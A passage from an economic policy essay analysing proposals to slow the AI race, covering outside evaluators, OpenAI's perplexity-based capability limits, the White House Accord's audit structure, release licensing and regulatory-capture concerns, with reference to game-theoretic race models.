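Amodei's first step is to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to each company so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026).

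Evaluators could help because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep each other to a slower pace only if they discover a breach soon enough. Rivals need to know reliably whether a company is keeping to the agreed speed, but they don't need to see its secrets. An evaluator who can report problems only to the company would improve its safety work but wouldn't reassure its rivals.

The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei says that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition authorities are suspicious of rivals that agree to compete less, with good reason. In the earlier quantity example, two firms that both cut their output earned more by keeping the price up. A government would have to allow cooperation on safety without allowing a cartel.

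The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments. Singh reports that Amodei has also raised the possibility of a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. But he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and better protect American models from theft and copying. These measures would give American companies more time to slow down before a Chinese rival caught up, but they might also make China less willing to coordinate.

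### A common limit on capability

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Altman supported the idea, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better).

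The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of this measure. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI says that major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. It expects more to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

A common limit would reduce the lasting advantage of being first, because a developer that reached the limit early would have to wait there while its rivals caught up. In the timing example, the race becomes impossible if that advantage shrinks enough to bring k below 0.64. However, the limit would have to cover every serious rival, or a firm outside it would gain customers from the others' restraint.

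Perplexity is a number that companies can compare, unlike a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. But it measures capability, not the probability of a catastrophe, so limiting it would not cap risk in the way Telser described. Pachocki says that later training brings out what a model can do, so a company could stop at the limit and then use that training to make its model more dangerous. Companies would also need a shared test that nobody had trained on, since OpenAI's figures come from its own data.

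Publishing scores without a binding limit could also encourage a close rival to speed up. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, a disaster became more likely when the teams could see each other's capabilities. Pachocki accepts that publishing scores shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but thinks the need for shared safety measures matters more. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start.

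### The White House Accord and control over releases

Altman presented the November proposal as a way to carry out a promise that his company had already made. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the four things that each company agreed to have:

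- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also doesn't say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use.

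The Accord could make a company more likely to find its own mistakes, which helps if it was releasing dangerous systems unknowingly. It does little to stop a return-maximiser that knows the risk and releases anyway because its rival will. The auditor reports to the company's own board, so the rival learns almost nothing, and a company that breaks its promise loses only its reputation. The text does allow for a stronger version: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

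Amodei asked for such laws in a second essay on 30 November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wants companies to assess the risks before they start training a new top model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and regulators could block a release, or even training and internal use, if they found the risk unacceptable. The law would also limit self-improving AI and control the pace of development.

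A power to block releases can directly stop firms from racing to release first. In the timing example with k at 0.8, both firms released early, although both would have earned more if both had waited. They would earn that higher profit under a law that required both to pass a perfect test before release. Return-maximising firms could therefore have a selfish reason to ask for such a law, even though each would break a voluntary promise to pass the test first.

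The result depends on treating rivals alike. A restriction on one company's model, like the one the US government requested for GPT-5.6, reduces the danger from that model but gives rivals a chance to take the early customers. If developers expect the government to restrict whichever company is most open about a model's dangers, they also have a reason to disclose less. A published standard that applied to every model above a set level of danger would avoid both problems.

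Governments are also racing one another. In May, Choi and colleagues pointed out that the US administration's AI plan prioritised removing regulation, and that the European Commission had proposed delaying parts of its AI Act until 2027. They argue that avoiding a global race may require the United States and China to cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons.

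### Do these measures protect the leading companies?

Critics are suspicious because the companies asking for regulation already lead the market. Amodei says that people have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping rules to serve its own interests, because it supports regulation. The economic argument behind the accusation is that complying with a rule is often a fixed cost, which takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Audits and tests costing $50 million a year would take 10% of revenue at a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but less than 0.1% at Anthropic if its revenue continued at its latest quarterly pace.

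Compulsory insurance could also keep newcomers out of the market. If the only insurer were a mutual owned by the leading developers, they could overcharge a newcomer for cover. The government would therefore have to supervise the insurer as well as the developers.

Some bills exempt smaller companies by applying only to those with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare, a website about law and national security. But startups dispute that this spares them the regulatory burden. Lawfare concludes that lawmakers should pay more attention to what AI companies actually experience than to the wording of any one bill.

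A revenue threshold also exempts small companies, which can release a dangerous model before they earn much money. In Polborn's model, where the least careful player sets the risk for everyone, one exempt developer could undo the others' caution. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover these companies, but it would bring back the fixed cost for any whose model crossed it. The government could pay for the tests, so that a newcomer with a dangerous model faced the same standard as Anthropic without having to pay as much to meet it.

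The accusation fits some measures better than others. A common limit on capability would restrict the leaders first and let weaker rivals catch up, so it would protect incumbents less than an expensive licence would. Whether the leading companies would profit from a rule is also a poor test of whether the public needs it. In the timing example, the rule that raises both firms' profits also keeps unsafe systems off the market.
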